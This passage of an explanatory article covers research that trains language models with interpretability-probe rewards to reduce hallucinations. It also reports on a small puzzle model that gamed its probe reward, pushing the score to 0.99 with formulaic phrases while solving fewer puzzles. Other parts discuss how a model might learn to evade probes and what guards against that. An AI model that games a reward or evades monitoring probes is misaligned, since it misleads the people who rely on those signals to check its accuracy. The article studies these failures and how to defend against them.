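Training alone therefore accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on later text, and 13 from the corrections themselves. A developer who ran the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

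That breakdown somewhat understates the effect of training, which also improved the corrections. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Applying the researchers' formula to their averages gives a reduction of about 57% for the trained model when it writes only one response per flagged claim, as the original did in that comparison. Still, much of the benefit requires no training. *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, reports that inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by about 25% even in the original model. An early correction can prevent errors that build on the first one, and it may also make the model more cautious.

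The probes detected 56% of the hallucinations in these replies. Of those, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. The 58% combines fixes and retractions, and a retraction leaves the false claim in the text before withdrawing it.

The main weakness in the evidence is that Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the final test, with the same instructions. If Gemini were biased against obscure facts, the bias would affect both the probes and the test, as with the labels Claude supplied for Obeso and colleagues. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong. A test with human fact-checkers or a different judge would be more convincing.

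The researchers did check for other ways the model could have gamed its training. When it ran without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per reply as the original, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, and the largest drop was 2 points, on MMLU. Gemini preferred its replies 50.9% of the time.

However, the model became much worse at defending true claims. When the probes wrongly flagged one, the original model kept it 38% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This follows from the reward, which gave nothing for keeping a claim, even a true one. The trained model abandoned about one true claim per reply in this way. In around 3% of replies, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model was describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case,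 when it said it had never heard of it. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Did the probes stay accurate?

Training on a probe's score could make the probe useless, because the model might learn to produce activations that score well without making its replies more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could then raise its reward only by changing its text, because the probes did not read its activations.

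The hallucination probes still worked well after training. Without inserted corrections, they detected about 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterward, when 88% of their flags were correct. With inserted corrections, the share they detected fell from about 62% to 56%. The probes selected which claims the model worked on, but their scores weren't part of the reward, so training created little incentive to evade them.

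The test was harder for the reward probes, because the model was trained directly to raise their scores. The researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with the trained model's hidden states and then with the original model's. The share of errors fixed or retracted was almost the same. The probes' rankings therefore carried over to the trained model's hidden states, though this comparison can't detect text that the probes score wrongly in both models.

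### When a higher score means worse answers

By contrast, Yeung and Ramaswamy's model solved fewer puzzles after they trained it for 100 steps with their puzzle probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of puzzles solved fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a weaker version of the model, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and the share solved fell from 30% to 17%.

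In the original model's attempts, right answers tended to come with tidy reasoning, and the probe had learned to use that style to predict correctness. Phrases such as "let me", "step by step" and "this works" correlated moderately with correctness (0.32). After the second run, every attempt contained at least three such phrases, compared with 15% of attempts by a model trained to get the right answer. Their correlation with correctness had fallen to 0.03. One attempt gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to make 25, although it equals 84.

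This probe also ran on a separate copy of the model, which the students replaced with the latest version each round. Using a separate copy can't stop a model from exploiting the probe through the text it writes. The students also claim that training made the probe's direction affect accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The claim rests on an 8-point difference in about 100 attempts, and most of that difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

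One student project with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a single kind of puzzle is weak evidence, but similar failures occur with other rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training too hard on an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the replies' scores from a better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward combined correctness with four other measures, including cost and grounding. Around step 1,302, accuracy had begun to fall while the behavioral measures were still improving. Neither case used hidden states, so they are evidence of the general risk but not of how quickly a probe would fail.

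Rewarding a model on its own written judgments may be no safer. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma using the scores it gave its own corrections, and it hallucinated more. They didn't repeat this experiment with their final method.

Several differences could explain why Gemma improved and the puzzle model collapsed. Gemma was much larger, its reward included checks for readability and specificity, and its reward probes had hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. The tests also differed, because an exact checker exposed the puzzle model's failure, while Gemini, which had supplied the probes' labels, judged Gemma's claims. If Gemma had learned to write text that both the probes and Gemini wrongly rate as accurate, the published test might not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could learn to evade the probes with more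 training.

One safeguard is to let the probe's score count only when an independent check agrees. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the score by the result of their exact checker, so wrong answers earned a reward of at most 0.1. With this reward, the model didn't collapse and got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% when trained on the checker alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant when they counted each puzzle once. The safeguard needs a reliable checker, which developers rarely have for open conversation.
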